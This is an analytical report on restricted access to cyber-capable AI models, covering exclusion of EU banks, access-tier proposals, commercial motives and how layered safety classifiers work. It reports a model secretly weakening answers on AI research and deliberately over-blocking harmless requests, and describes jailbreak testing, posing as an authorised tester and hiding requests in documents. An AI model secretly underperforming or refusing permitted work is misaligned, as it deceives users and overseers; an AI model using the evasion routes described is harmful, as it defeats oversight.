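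Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, in most cases affecting more than 100 million people. This is a reasonable way to ration a scarce tool, but it gives more weight to how many people an attack would affect than to how badly it would harm them. A company whose infusion pumps are in 500 hospitals would probably fall far short of 100 million people, even if a flaw in the pumps could kill patients. So would a regional bank. Both may still benefit if their suppliers are partners, but no outsider would be looking for flaws in the code they wrote themselves.

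The programme was also tiny compared with the need Anthropic described. It wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if that means only 200,000, Glasswing's roughly 200 members were one in a thousand. Anthropic pointed everyone else to Claude Security, a product that uses its public models to scan code and suggest repairs, and offered trusted security teams some of the tools it had built for its partners. Filters on the public models could still interfere with legitimate security work.

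Open-source maintainers have mostly received money and a promise of access rather than the model itself. In June, Anthropic still listed maintainers of critical software among the groups it planned to prioritise next. Meanwhile, partners were using Mythos Preview to search open-source code for flaws, so volunteers had to deal with the resulting reports whether or not they could use the model. Anthropic said it was discussing with others how to expand efforts to review and patch these flaws, and was working on making reports easier to handle. Maintainers with direct access could also use the model to write and check fixes, the work that has fallen furthest behind.

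Many small firms could not do much with a restricted model if they had one. The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security* reported that smaller banks in the euro area have long relied on outside companies to run their systems, and are less able than the largest banks to patch quickly. Their suppliers' access probably matters more to them than their own. This supports Anthropic's preference for vendors, as long as it includes the lesser-known ones that serve small customers.

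Academics fared worst in the first two rounds. The June announcement mentioned "safety testers" as a future priority but no programme for university researchers. Since October, security teams have been able to apply without an invitation, and life scientists can apply for Mythos 5.2. A medical-device researcher without a security team or an institution to vouch for them may still struggle to qualify.

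### European banks and the EU

Europe's banks became the best-documented case of exclusion. JPMorganChase was a launch partner, and Bank of America had been testing the model from the start, according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026). No euro-area bank had access. On 21 April Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, called for all relevant institutions to have access so that the model would not distort competition (Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says*, 2026). The same day, Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026) cited three people who expected the banks to get it soon, one of whom said possibly within days.

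In early May Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said the bank was studying defences against attacks that use Mythos but was at a disadvantage because it had no access to the model. By the middle of the month, large American banks were hurrying to fix scores of weaknesses that Mythos had found, Burger and Becker reported for Reuters. Japan's three largest banks were likely to start using it about two weeks later. Frank Elderson, the vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory arm, told banks in the euro area that lack of access was "not an excuse for inaction" and made it even more important to act at once.

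Nagel's complaint about competition is separate from the complaint about safety, but the two overlap. If an American bank repairs its systems early, a German bank may become a more attractive target even though its own software is no worse, because criminals tend to attack where defences are weaker. Banks also depend on one another to settle payments, so a failure at an unprotected bank could spread to protected ones.

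On 6 May, the European Parliament's Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection debated the security risks of models like Mythos. Anthropic did not attend and gave the "short notice" of the invitation as its reason, which the Dutch member Kim van Sparrentak called "extremely worrying" (Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*). Lucilla Sioli, who directs the European Commission's AI Office, told members that from 2 August the Commission could demand access to models to evaluate them, fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover and, in extreme cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU (Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*). None of these powers would let the Commission make a developer give a customer, such as a bank, access to a model like Mythos.

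The Commission therefore had to negotiate. On 11 May its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it had met Anthropic four or five times without getting access. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported that OpenAI was by then offering GPT-5.5-Cyber to the Commission's AI Office, European governments and businesses. OpenAI's George Osborne, a former British finance minister, said companies like his should not be the only judges of cyber safety. The offer also served OpenAI's business, but it showed that a developer could share a restricted model with EU authorities without apparent disaster.

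Spain described the talks with Anthropic as deadlocked. It is hard to establish how much of the delay was Anthropic's choice, because the White House opposed giving the model to more organisations at the time. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested to Schaefer that Anthropic wanted only the best outside testers, with little risk of leaks and little bureaucracy. He called the EU's AI Office an unknown quantity, whereas Britain's AISI had a proven record. AISI also has no regulatory power, which makes it easier for a developer to trust with unflattering results. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, gives this lack of regulatory power as the reason the leading companies have preferred AISI.

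Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco at the end of May, and within days Anthropic had agreed to let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, join Glasswing (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026). The Belgian company Euroclear, which settles securities trades, confirmed on 4 June that it was getting access too (Nieuws.nl's *Euroclear krijgt toegang tot AI-model Mythos van Anthropic*, 2026). ENISA could not start using the model until the EU set up its own security safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*.

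On 12 June, the US issued an order against access by foreign nationals. Cisco and Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, kept Mythos Preview, but ENISA lost its access (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). The agency may never have used the model before losing access. Euro-area banks still didn't have Mythos on 7 July, when the ECB gave them until the end of October to submit plans against AI-enabled attacks (Canepa, *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*).

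Although Britain is outside the EU, very few banks there had access that July, and those that did were mainly the British branches of American lenders. The head of one of the largest British banks said that big lenders had no date for getting it. According to a Reuters report on Euronext's website, Anthropic said it had begun to offer Mythos 5 outside the United States and was coordinating further access with the US government. American customers came first and even close allies had to wait, which weakens the idea that Anthropic singled out the EU because of its regulations.

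Anthropic did attend a second hearing in the Parliament on 14 July. Members had asked for its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, but the company sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff. Van Sparrentak concluded that Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe" (White, in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*). ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, three months after the first partners got access. It already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

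Giving one agency access does not protect individual banks. European security teams can now apply to Anthropic's tiers, but it is unclear how many euro-area banks have been accepted. The dispute over Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 has mattered less since November, because banks can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a comparable model, and run it on their own machines. Access is a bigger concern for stronger models such as GPT-6 Cyber, for which European banks again depend on decisions made in the United States.

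### The planned EU blueprint

In July the European Commission announced a "European Blueprint for structured access" to AI with advanced cyber abilities, due in the last quarter of 2026. It did not appear to have published the document by the start of December. According to the Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), safety may justify restricting access, but developers often don't make clear which criteria they use or how an organisation can apply.

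The blueprint will set out criteria for different kinds of applicants, including public authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, security companies and researchers. It will also cover the security applicants must have, a common procedure for admitting them, and what the EU should do if a developer or a foreign government withdraws access. The June order made the need for a plan for withdrawn access obvious. The Commission will also consider joint purchasing, which could give smaller organisations a better chance of getting access than applying alone.

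The blueprint will not oblige developers to do anything. It could still help if developers mainly struggle to tell which European applicants they can trust, because the EU would do some of that checking for them. It can do little if the US government is the obstacle, or if a developer prefers to serve other customers first. The Commission also plans a secure platform where organisations can test AI on simulated systems. Participants must arrange their own access to the models and pay their own costs, so the platform would not help a hospital get a restricted model.

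### Access by identity and purpose

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber partly solves the problem by letting people apply instead of waiting for an invitation. From April, it aimed to admit many more users than Glasswing had. Independent researchers and maintainers of small projects can join without working for a company that OpenAI considers important.

OpenAI's models give more help at higher levels of access, so the company can offer many people what most defensive work requires and reserve more dangerous help, such as with attacking a live system in an authorised test, for a small group. But applicants to the higher levels face much the same gatekeeping as at Anthropic, and OpenAI itself picked the first Daybreak Red customers for GPT-6 Cyber.

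An identity check establishes who someone is, but not what they intend to do. A criminal with a valid passport and no record could pass it, as could someone using a stolen identity. The check mainly deters people who fear getting caught, because OpenAI can connect a suspicious request to a name and close the account. That should stop many casual offenders, but it is much weaker against foreign spies, who can get convincing papers and have little to fear from the police where they live. Checking an applicant's purpose as well makes deception harder, since someone who claims to be testing a bank's network can be asked to show the bank's permission. However, it also takes more time and favours people backed by an employer.

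In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose that independent bodies such as national AI safety institutes, rather than developers, assign each model to one of three access tiers. Models for learning would be open to all, including as open weights. More capable models for research and business would require registration and increasingly strict checks. Frontier models would go only to vetted organisations, under agreements that allow the operator to log their use and end their access.

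These bodies would rate a model on its capability, its autonomy, the harm it could do in its field, and its intended use and safety record. The highest of the four ratings would decide the tier, so a company could not get a dangerous model into the open tier by calling it educational. Toh and Jain also express the permitted breadth of access as a formula:

B = max{X : R(C, A, D, K(X, S)) ≤ R_max}

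X is the level of access, from 0, where nobody has access, to 1, where anyone can download the model anonymously. R is the expected risk, which depends on capability (C), autonomy (A), possible harm in the field (D) and how much control (K) the operator keeps. Control weakens as access widens and strengthens as the safety record (S) improves. The regulator sets the highest acceptable risk, R_max, and B is the widest access that keeps risk within that limit.

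The formula has no term for attacks that defenders prevent. This is a serious omission for a dual-use model, because wider access helps defenders as well as attackers. Expanding access from 50 trusted hospitals and banks to 500 could lower total harm even though it raises the chance of a leak. A regulator who counted only the added risk would approve too few organizations.

MAIAM would also change less for excluded defenders than it appears to. Mythos 5 would almost certainly be placed in the top tier, where vetted organisations get monitored access, much as they do now. A public body would have more legitimacy than Anthropic to write the rules, but Toh and Jain give it no method for choosing between a hospital and a bank when it cannot admit both. They do require access for auditors and for people who test safeguards, which would help some of the researchers Schneier and Lie had in mind.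 The proposal is untested, and Toh and Jain concede that it concentrates capability in fewer hands and that some developers will publish their weights anyway.

### Funding researchers and putting defenders first

Schneier and Lie wanted academic and civil-society researchers to receive funding as well as access to the models, because a thorough search of a large program can use many millions of tokens, which is expensive at Anthropic's prices. Grants could also direct attention to software that vendors and paying customers have little reason to examine, such as the software in old medical devices still in use.

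The worry about professors and graduate students is a reason to design such access carefully, but not to refuse it. Researchers could work on the developer's servers under individual accounts, with logs and a fixed list of systems they may test. This would limit what a careless student could leak. Someone could still misuse a discovery, but so could an employee at a Glasswing partner.

Putting defenders first is the least controversial remedy, and Glasswing, Daybreak and Google's Fairwind Program all claim to do it. Choosing among defenders is harder. In the first weeks, it makes sense to favor vendors with the most users, because one repair by a major vendor can protect hundreds of millions of people. After that, another team searching the same browsers probably adds less than a specialist examining hospital equipment that nobody has checked. People who can write and ship repairs should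 also come before those who can only add reports to the backlog.

### Can restricting access make things less safe?

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that limiting access may move risks elsewhere if people have no supervised alternative. Users who cannot get a model legally may turn to unapproved tools, smuggled hardware or providers in countries with weaker rules. The authorities can then see less of what people are doing, while countries without their own computing infrastructure become more dependent on a few foreign companies.

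Gomes cites several signs that this happens. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The research company Gartner surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders, and 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model in January 2025 despite severe limits on the chips it could buy.

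This is good evidence that people get round restrictions, but not that the restrictions made anyone less safe. The smuggling shows that people still wanted the chips after the ban, but without it they might have got many more. Employees' use of forbidden chatbots to write emails tells us little about criminals looking for a model that can break into banks. Gomes is also mainly concerned with limits on open-weight models, whereas Glasswing restricts a model that runs on Anthropic's own servers, so Anthropic could supervise far more users without giving anyone the weights.

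There are hints of displacement in Europe. BNP Paribas, the largest bank in the euro area, is helping the French company Mistral develop a counterpart to Mythos, according to The Next Web's *BNP Paribas works with Mistral on a European answer to Anthropic’s Mythos*. The bank remains under European supervision and may end up less dependent on the United States. In October, American and European regulators were questioning banks about Chinese-built models (Constantin (2026), in *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks*), but this does not show that any bank chose a Chinese model because it could not get Mythos.

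Gomes also acknowledges that the main danger of the alternative is that anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to drop its safeguards, sometimes with only a few dozen examples. He proposes countering this with chips that can prove which software they are running and limit what unapproved users do with them. Existing chips mostly lack these features and will stay in use for years, so the proposal offers little protection against models that people can download today.

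His warning applies best once a comparable open-weight model exists. An attacker whom Anthropic turned away in April 2026 had no such model to switch to, but one has been free to download since November. Excluded defenders can use it too, but by the time it appeared, American banks had been repairing their systems with Mythos for seven months.

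## Do the restrictions protect the public or the developer's business?

The organisations that had to wait for Mythos could only trust that Anthropic was holding it back for safety. Many critics suspect that the company's warnings also serve its business. Anthropic had reason to want investors' attention. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing just over a week before it launched Fable 5.

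The suspicion that the restrictions protect the developer's business combines three claims that need different evidence: that alarm about a model advertises it, that Anthropic kept Mythos Preview scarce because it lacked the computing power to serve more customers, and that limits on use hold back competitors. A restriction can both protect the public and benefit the developer, so proof of a commercial benefit does not show that the safety reason is false.

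### Alarm as advertising

Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI competes with Anthropic, compared Anthropic's approach to telling people you are about to bomb them and then offering to sell them a shelter for $100 million. Warning that a model is too dangerous to release also promotes it, by implying that it is very powerful. OpenAI had faced the same accusation over GPT-2.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, doubted Anthropic's April announcement from the start, betting in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that the danger was smaller than the company claimed. He quoted a friend in cybersecurity who complained that outsiders could not test the model and that it was unclear how much people had helped it find the flaws. Marcus, who had not used the model either, still credited Anthropic with "admirable restraint"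 for not releasing it. Another friend had told him that nobody can separate real concern from fear used as marketing, and Marcus concluded that governments should oversee releases.

Later independent tests settled part of this dispute by confirming Mythos Preview's lead in building exploits. An accurate warning can still be good advertising, and Anthropic may have wanted both effects, but the accusation is much weaker if the warning was largely true.

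Anthropic also gave up sales by offering its best model only to a small group of organisations for two months, and it subsidised their use. If it had cared only about revenue, it would probably have sold the model more widely from the start.

It is unclear how much restricting the model cost Anthropic. Customers who wanted it in April could buy Fable 5 in June, so Anthropic may have delayed many sales without losing them. Anthropic could also use its models itself in the meantime. By June its researchers were automating much of their work with Fable and Mythos, according to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*. If Anthropic had no computing power to spare in April, it could not have served many more customers even without the restriction.

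### A shortage of computing power

Large models are expensive to run, and a company without enough chips has to turn customers away or charge them more. Calling a model too dangerous for wide release may sound better than admitting to a shortage of chips. Some facts fit this explanation. Anthropic charged partners 2.5 times as much per token for Mythos Preview as it later charged the public for Fable 5. *Behold Mythos!* (2026), an article in AI researcher Andrew Ng's newsletter The Batch, reported that subscribers might face extra charges for Fable 5 from late June. In the week of the launch, Transformer reported that Anthropic had signed more than a dozen letters of intent to lease data centres totalling over one gigawatt of capacity.

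This is weak evidence. A high price can reflect high costs, strong demand or both. OpenAI was negotiating for a ten-gigawatt data centre that same week, so Anthropic was not unusual in seeking more capacity. Neither the prices nor the leases show how much spare capacity Anthropic had in April.

A chip shortage also fits badly with what Anthropic did in June. Fable 5 should cost about as much to run as Mythos 5, because the underlying model is the same, yet Anthropic sold it to everybody. A company short of chips would limit how much people use a model, but Anthropic limited what they could use it for. A customer could give Fable 5 an enormous programming job but could not get a short exploit from it. A shortage may have helped keep the first group of partners small, but it does not explain filters that block particular subjects.

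### The hidden limit on AI research

The claim about competitors has much better evidence, most of it from Anthropic. In the launch post for Fable 5, the company listed the three areas its classifiers covered and promised to tell users whenever a weaker model answered. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) pointed out that the post left out a fourth restriction. Anthropic disclosed that restriction only on page 13 of the model's system card, a 319-page document about its abilities, safety tests and safeguards.

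The fourth restriction covered work on developing frontier language models. Anthropic's examples were the pipelines for a model's first and largest phase of training, the systems that spread training over many chips, and the design of those chips. Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful without telling the user. It could change the prompt before it reached the model, alter the model's internal activity, or add a small set of retrained parameters. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

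Critics found the passage within hours. Dean Ball, a former AI policy adviser in the Trump White House, called the hidden weakening "shockingly hostile". He also wrote that it greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety hype to justify monopolies, Goldman reported. The critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, said that concentrating such abilities in a few hands slows scientific progress.

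Anthropic backed down late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the launch. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the company would now openly pass these requests to Opus 4.8, as it already did with cybersecurity and biology. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Anthropic apologised and said it had chosen a hidden safeguard because it could be narrower, flag fewer harmless requests and be ready sooner. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, the company said, so it has to be robust and takes longer to build.

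By Anthropic's account, it hid the restriction partly to launch quickly. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert replied that a company should not release a model if it cannot meet its safety targets.

The restriction remains. In its apps, Anthropic now sends flagged requests about frontier model development to Opus 5 and notifies the user. Developers who connect their own software to Fable get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback. In September they also had to pay for these refusals, even when the classifier blocked a request before the model wrote anything. Anthropic said the charge was meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It did not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same stage.

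### Why hiding a limit is a separate wrong

A user who gets a refusal can object, rephrase the question or go to a competitor, but one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may spend weeks on bad code or give up a good idea because it seemed to fail.

One bad answer is very weak evidence that a developer is weakening its model. Suppose a model normally solves 60% of a team's problems but only 45% when weakened, and the team thinks there is a 50% chance that it is being weakened. After one failure, the team should raise that probability to just 58%. A long run of failures would be stronger evidence, but only if the team knew how often the unrestricted model succeeds. Ordinary customers could not measure this for Fable 5 because they had no unrestricted version.

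Evaluators had the same problem. If Fable 5 did badly on a test of AI research, they could not know whether the model was weak or restricted, so outsiders could not use the public model to check the ability that Anthropic gave as its reason for the restriction.

Secrecy also hides mistakes, because users cannot report that a harmless request was flagged if they never find out. Anthropic could also have widened the restriction without anyone outside noticing. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes safety researchers who hesitated to use the model because they could not tell whether their work would trigger the restriction. Many of them study whether an AI system might secretly underperform while appearing to help, and Anthropic had arranged for its model to do this. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert called such a model "categorically misaligned".

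One security argument for hiding a filter is that attackers learn from seeing which requests it blocks. But *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* notes that this makes it odd that Anthropic used visible filters for hacking and biology, where misuse could do more immediate harm. However, Anthropic expected the visible version to block more harmless requests. One reader of Lambert's newsletter said that Fable 5 had flagged a question about why few researchers had followed up a 2012 paper.

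### Does the safety reason stand on its own?

Anthropic's reason for the limit, given in its *System Card* (2026), is a worry about speeding up developers who might build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards, though the company is uncertain how severe this risk is. This reason does not depend on secrecy. Anthropic's terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit also works on companies willing to break a contract. The concern fits Anthropic's call around the same time for an "option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, reported in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

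Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, thought the policy was backwards. In a thread that Willison quoted, he argued that a company worried about AI speeding up its own development should stop using its best model for that work and let everyone else have it. The frontier would stop advancing while others caught up. Howard does not want a slowdown himself, but he thinks those who do should start with their own lab. His rule would work only if every developer followed it, because otherwise the first one to catch up could move ahead. He is right, though, that Anthropic's limit slows its competitors without slowing Anthropic.

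A bigger problem is that the limit does not target the developers Anthropic says it is worried about, those with poor safeguards. Its classifier screens requests by subject, so it treats a careful laboratory, a reckless one and a university alike. For security work, Anthropic checks applicants and gives those it approves more freedom. Lambert proposed something similar for academics and non-profit researchers. If Anthropic also admitted companies that could show adequate safeguards, it would address the danger it describes and do less damage to competition.

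The evidence of danger was also weaker here than for hacking. In the same system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its own researchers, and it saw no sustained AI-driven doubling of its pace of progress. A smaller speed-up could still matter, and Anthropic's models have improved since June. But when Anthropic imposed the limit, it was acting on a risk it expected to grow, while the danger from exploits was already well documented.

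Anthropic's labels mix the purposes of protecting the public and protecting its business. One heading in the system card calls the original version "competitive use safeguards". *Claude API — Refusals and Fallback* (2026), spokes-wiki's notes on Anthropic's developer documentation, likewise describes the blocked category as work on competing models that the commercial terms restrict. The claim that the limit holds back competitors is well supported, because Anthropic designed it to do that.

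It is much harder to establish whether safety was a pretext. Anthropic may have wanted to protect its profits, to keep an American advantage over foreign adversaries, or to build a lead large enough that it could later afford to slow down. The newsletter Transformer discusses all three motives and concludes that nobody can tell from the company's conduct which one it had, because each would lead to the same restriction. It argues that the more useful question is who should have the power to decide.

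*Behold Mythos!* objected to the limit even with a notice, comparing it to a hypothetical Microsoft ban on using Windows to build competing applications. The comparison is fair as a warning about market power, but it leaves out Anthropic's claim that what a competitor builds could itself be dangerous, which few people would say about a competing Windows application.

### The dispute over open-weight models

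The same suspicion returned in July, after Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the price. The Trump administration was considering sanctions on Chinese developers accused of copying American models through distillation. Nvidia organised an open letter urging policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely, and 77 companies signed it, according to PPC Land. OpenAI and Google added their names within days. Anthropic was then the most prominent company that had not signed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

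Critics had already accused the big laboratories of seeking rules that would suit them. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) cited David Sacks, an administration adviser, who warned of regulatory capture, saying that safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in an Anthropic post on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop criminals or foreign armies from using those models.

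Amodei asked for three other measures: tighter controls on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He did not accept the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology, someone might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to deploy.

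Techdirt (2026) replied that these requests would still hinder cheaper competitors, and questioned what a crackdown on distillation would add to safety if testing catches dangerous models however they were trained. This is a good objection where the danger is misuse by criminals, but Amodei's main argument for the crackdown concerned authoritarian governments, which could train a model in secret for their armies and never submit it for testing. A crackdown might help there by making such models harder to build. It would also protect Anthropic's revenue, because distillation lets competitors offer similar abilities for less.

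Techdirt also worried that only the largest companies could afford mandatory tests. Amodei's version would reduce this problem by exempting less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. A company that gives away a frontier model would still pay the full cost of testing, with less income from the model to cover it.

Anthropic's refusal to sign is poor evidence that it wants to suppress open models, because it publicly opposed a ban that Amodei admitted would shield it from competition. The other side has commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, and Amodei's first measure would curb its sales to China.

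At least one case supports the letter's claim that open models help defenders. After a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, American closed tools refused to analyse the attacker's code. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did the work instead and reviewed more than 17,000 actions, The Next Web reported. Because the case concerns cybersecurity, it provides little evidence about Amodei's fears over biology, which he wanted to see settled by testing before release.

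## How do the safeguards on a public version work, and what do they block by mistake?

A defender's request often looks just like an attacker's, so safeguards commonly block defenders by mistake, as happened when tools refused to help Hugging Face. Anthropic expects each safeguard on Fable 5 to fail some of the time, so it uses several at once, an approach known as defence in depth.

### One request, step by step

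Suppose a programmer gives Fable 5 a program that crashes and asks for a working exploit, to convince colleagues that the crash is dangerous. A criminal could send the same request.

The first layer is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which works best when the malice is obvious, as in a request for ransomware. It probably would not stop the programmer. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, which it released in September, the model refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models but still helped with dual-use security tasks. It was also somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept unverifiable claims of authorisation. A criminal who poses as a security tester may therefore get past this layer.

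The classifiers work in two stages, according to SC Media's report on Fable 5's system card. First, a probe that uses very little compute screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. The probe flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity and passes it to a separate language model, which examines the conversation. The two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. It would almost certainly block the programmer's request.

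The probe can be oversensitive without annoying anyone, because a flag only sends the exchange to a second classifier for a closer look. Missing a dangerous exchange is more serious, because the second classifier never examines it and only the model's own training can still stop the answer.

The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. This makes it harder to hide a harmful request in a document, but it also means that text the user didn't write can cause a block. For example, if an administrator uploads the log of a break-in, the intruder's commands might trigger the classifiers.

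In Anthropic's apps, the blocked request then goes to Opus 4.8, and a notice names the model that answered. The fallback is meant to limit an attacker to the help the weaker model already gives. Opus 4.8 has its own filters, so the programmer may not get an exploit from it either. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, which can trigger the same block again because the flagged request is still in the conversation. If a user tries to extract the model's reasoning, Anthropic blocks the request without a fallback.

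The last layer is monitoring after the fact. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including that of business customers, and looks for patterns of misuse. This can expose a new jailbreak, or an attacker who has spread a task over many requests that each look harmless. But it may come too late, because Anthropic can close the attacker's account but cannot take back an exploit the attacker has already saved.

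Monitoring also means customers give up some confidentiality. Anthropic promised to log every time an employee looks at the stored data, and not to train models on it. In September it announced an alternative for companies, which would keep the data in cloud storage they control, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’*.

### How Anthropic trains the classifiers

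Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company trains a filter from a constitution, a list of rules in plain language about what to allow and what to block. The rules might allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude uses the rules to write many harmful and harmless sample requests and answers. The researchers translate some samples into other languages, rewrite others in the style of known jailbreaks, and train the filter to tell the two kinds apart. To reduce false positives, they add a set of harmless questions from a contractor.

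When the filter blocks too much or a new kind of attack appears, Anthropic can change the rules, generate new samples and retrain the classifier. But a classifier trained on artificial samples can misclassify real requests that don't resemble them. For Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters, Anthropic started with a collection of exchanges that broke its rules and added attacks generated by its automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works on its own, because these make widespread abuse possible.

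The 2025 study tested the first classifiers on 10,000 computer-generated attack prompts. With only the model's own training to stop them, 86% of the prompts got a harmful answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the classifiers added, 4.4% did. The classifiers increased computing power use by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. The prompts included many of the most effective attacks of the time, but people can adapt when an attack fails. In a public challenge that month, one team found a universal jailbreak.

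Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, from January 2026, presents the two-stage design that Fable 5 later used. The original filters checked requests and answers separately, so a harmful answer could get through if it looked innocent without the question. The new classifier checks both together. This cut successful jailbreaks by more than half in tests with human attackers, but increased compute by 50%. Adding a first-stage probe that needs little compute reduced the whole system's extra compute to about 1%, because the classifier now checks only what the probe flags.

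Testers found one serious vulnerability in the new system and no universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. The system wrongly refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of real traffic on another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic calls this an 87% drop in wrongful refusals, but the comparison is weak because the earlier figure of 0.38 points was a statistically insignificant difference between filtered and unfiltered models in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The robustness figures are also hard to compare, because the 2025 test used attacks selected for their effectiveness, while the 198,000 attempts include everything the testers tried. The clearest improvement is that the safeguards now need less computing power.

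We can infer little about Fable 5 from either error rate. Anthropic developed these filters mainly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few customers have reason to ask about. Cybersecurity overlaps with ordinary programming, so a filter for it is likely to catch many more harmless requests.

### Four categories and a safety margin

When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published the categories its cybersecurity classifiers are trained to distinguish.

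| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a water supply | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits; staging an authorised attack on a company's network | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
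| Benign use | Debugging; repairing known flaws; investigating a break-in | Allow |

Even the prohibited category includes some legitimate work. Defenders regularly practise evading detection, for example, but Anthropic blocks help with this because evasion can do great harm and is common in real attacks. For high-risk work, the difference between a professional tester and an attacker is usually the network owner's permission, and a classifier cannot tell from the text of a request whether the owner has given it.

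Fable 5's rule for finding vulnerabilities was based on uplift, meaning what the model could do beyond other widely available models. Anthropic wanted to allow searches for flaws that those models could also find and block searches for flaws that only Fable could find. The rule is hard to apply because a request to check a file looks the same whether the flaw in it is simple or subtle.

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic adopted a rule that is easier to apply. The model may look for flaws in source code, which is what programmers write, but not in compiled programs, which are what customers usually receive. Anthropic reasons that defenders tend to have the source code and attackers often don't. The rule suits a company checking its own software, but not a hospital that wants to examine an old infusion pump whose maker never shared the code.

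The safety margin is a set of probably harmless requests that Anthropic deliberately blocks to miss fewer harmful ones. It covers much of the low-risk category and some benign requests. The margin also makes minor jailbreaks less useful, because an attacker who gets just past the filter reaches only requests that were unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic made Fable 5's margin much larger than any earlier model's. It knew this would frustrate users, but preferred it to delaying the model's other abilities until the filters were more precise.

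### Why most blocks hit harmless requests

Attackers are rare among a public model's users, so even an accurate classifier mostly blocks harmless requests. Suppose 100 of a million requests are malicious, and a classifier catches 95% of those while flagging 1% of the harmless ones. It blocks 95 malicious requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the requests it blocks are malicious.

| Illustrative filter | Malicious requests blocked | Malicious requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
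|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, flags 1% of harmless requests | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Wider margin: catches 99%, flags 5% | 99 | 1 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| Better classifier: catches 95%, flags 0.1% | 95 | 5 | about 1,000 | 9% |

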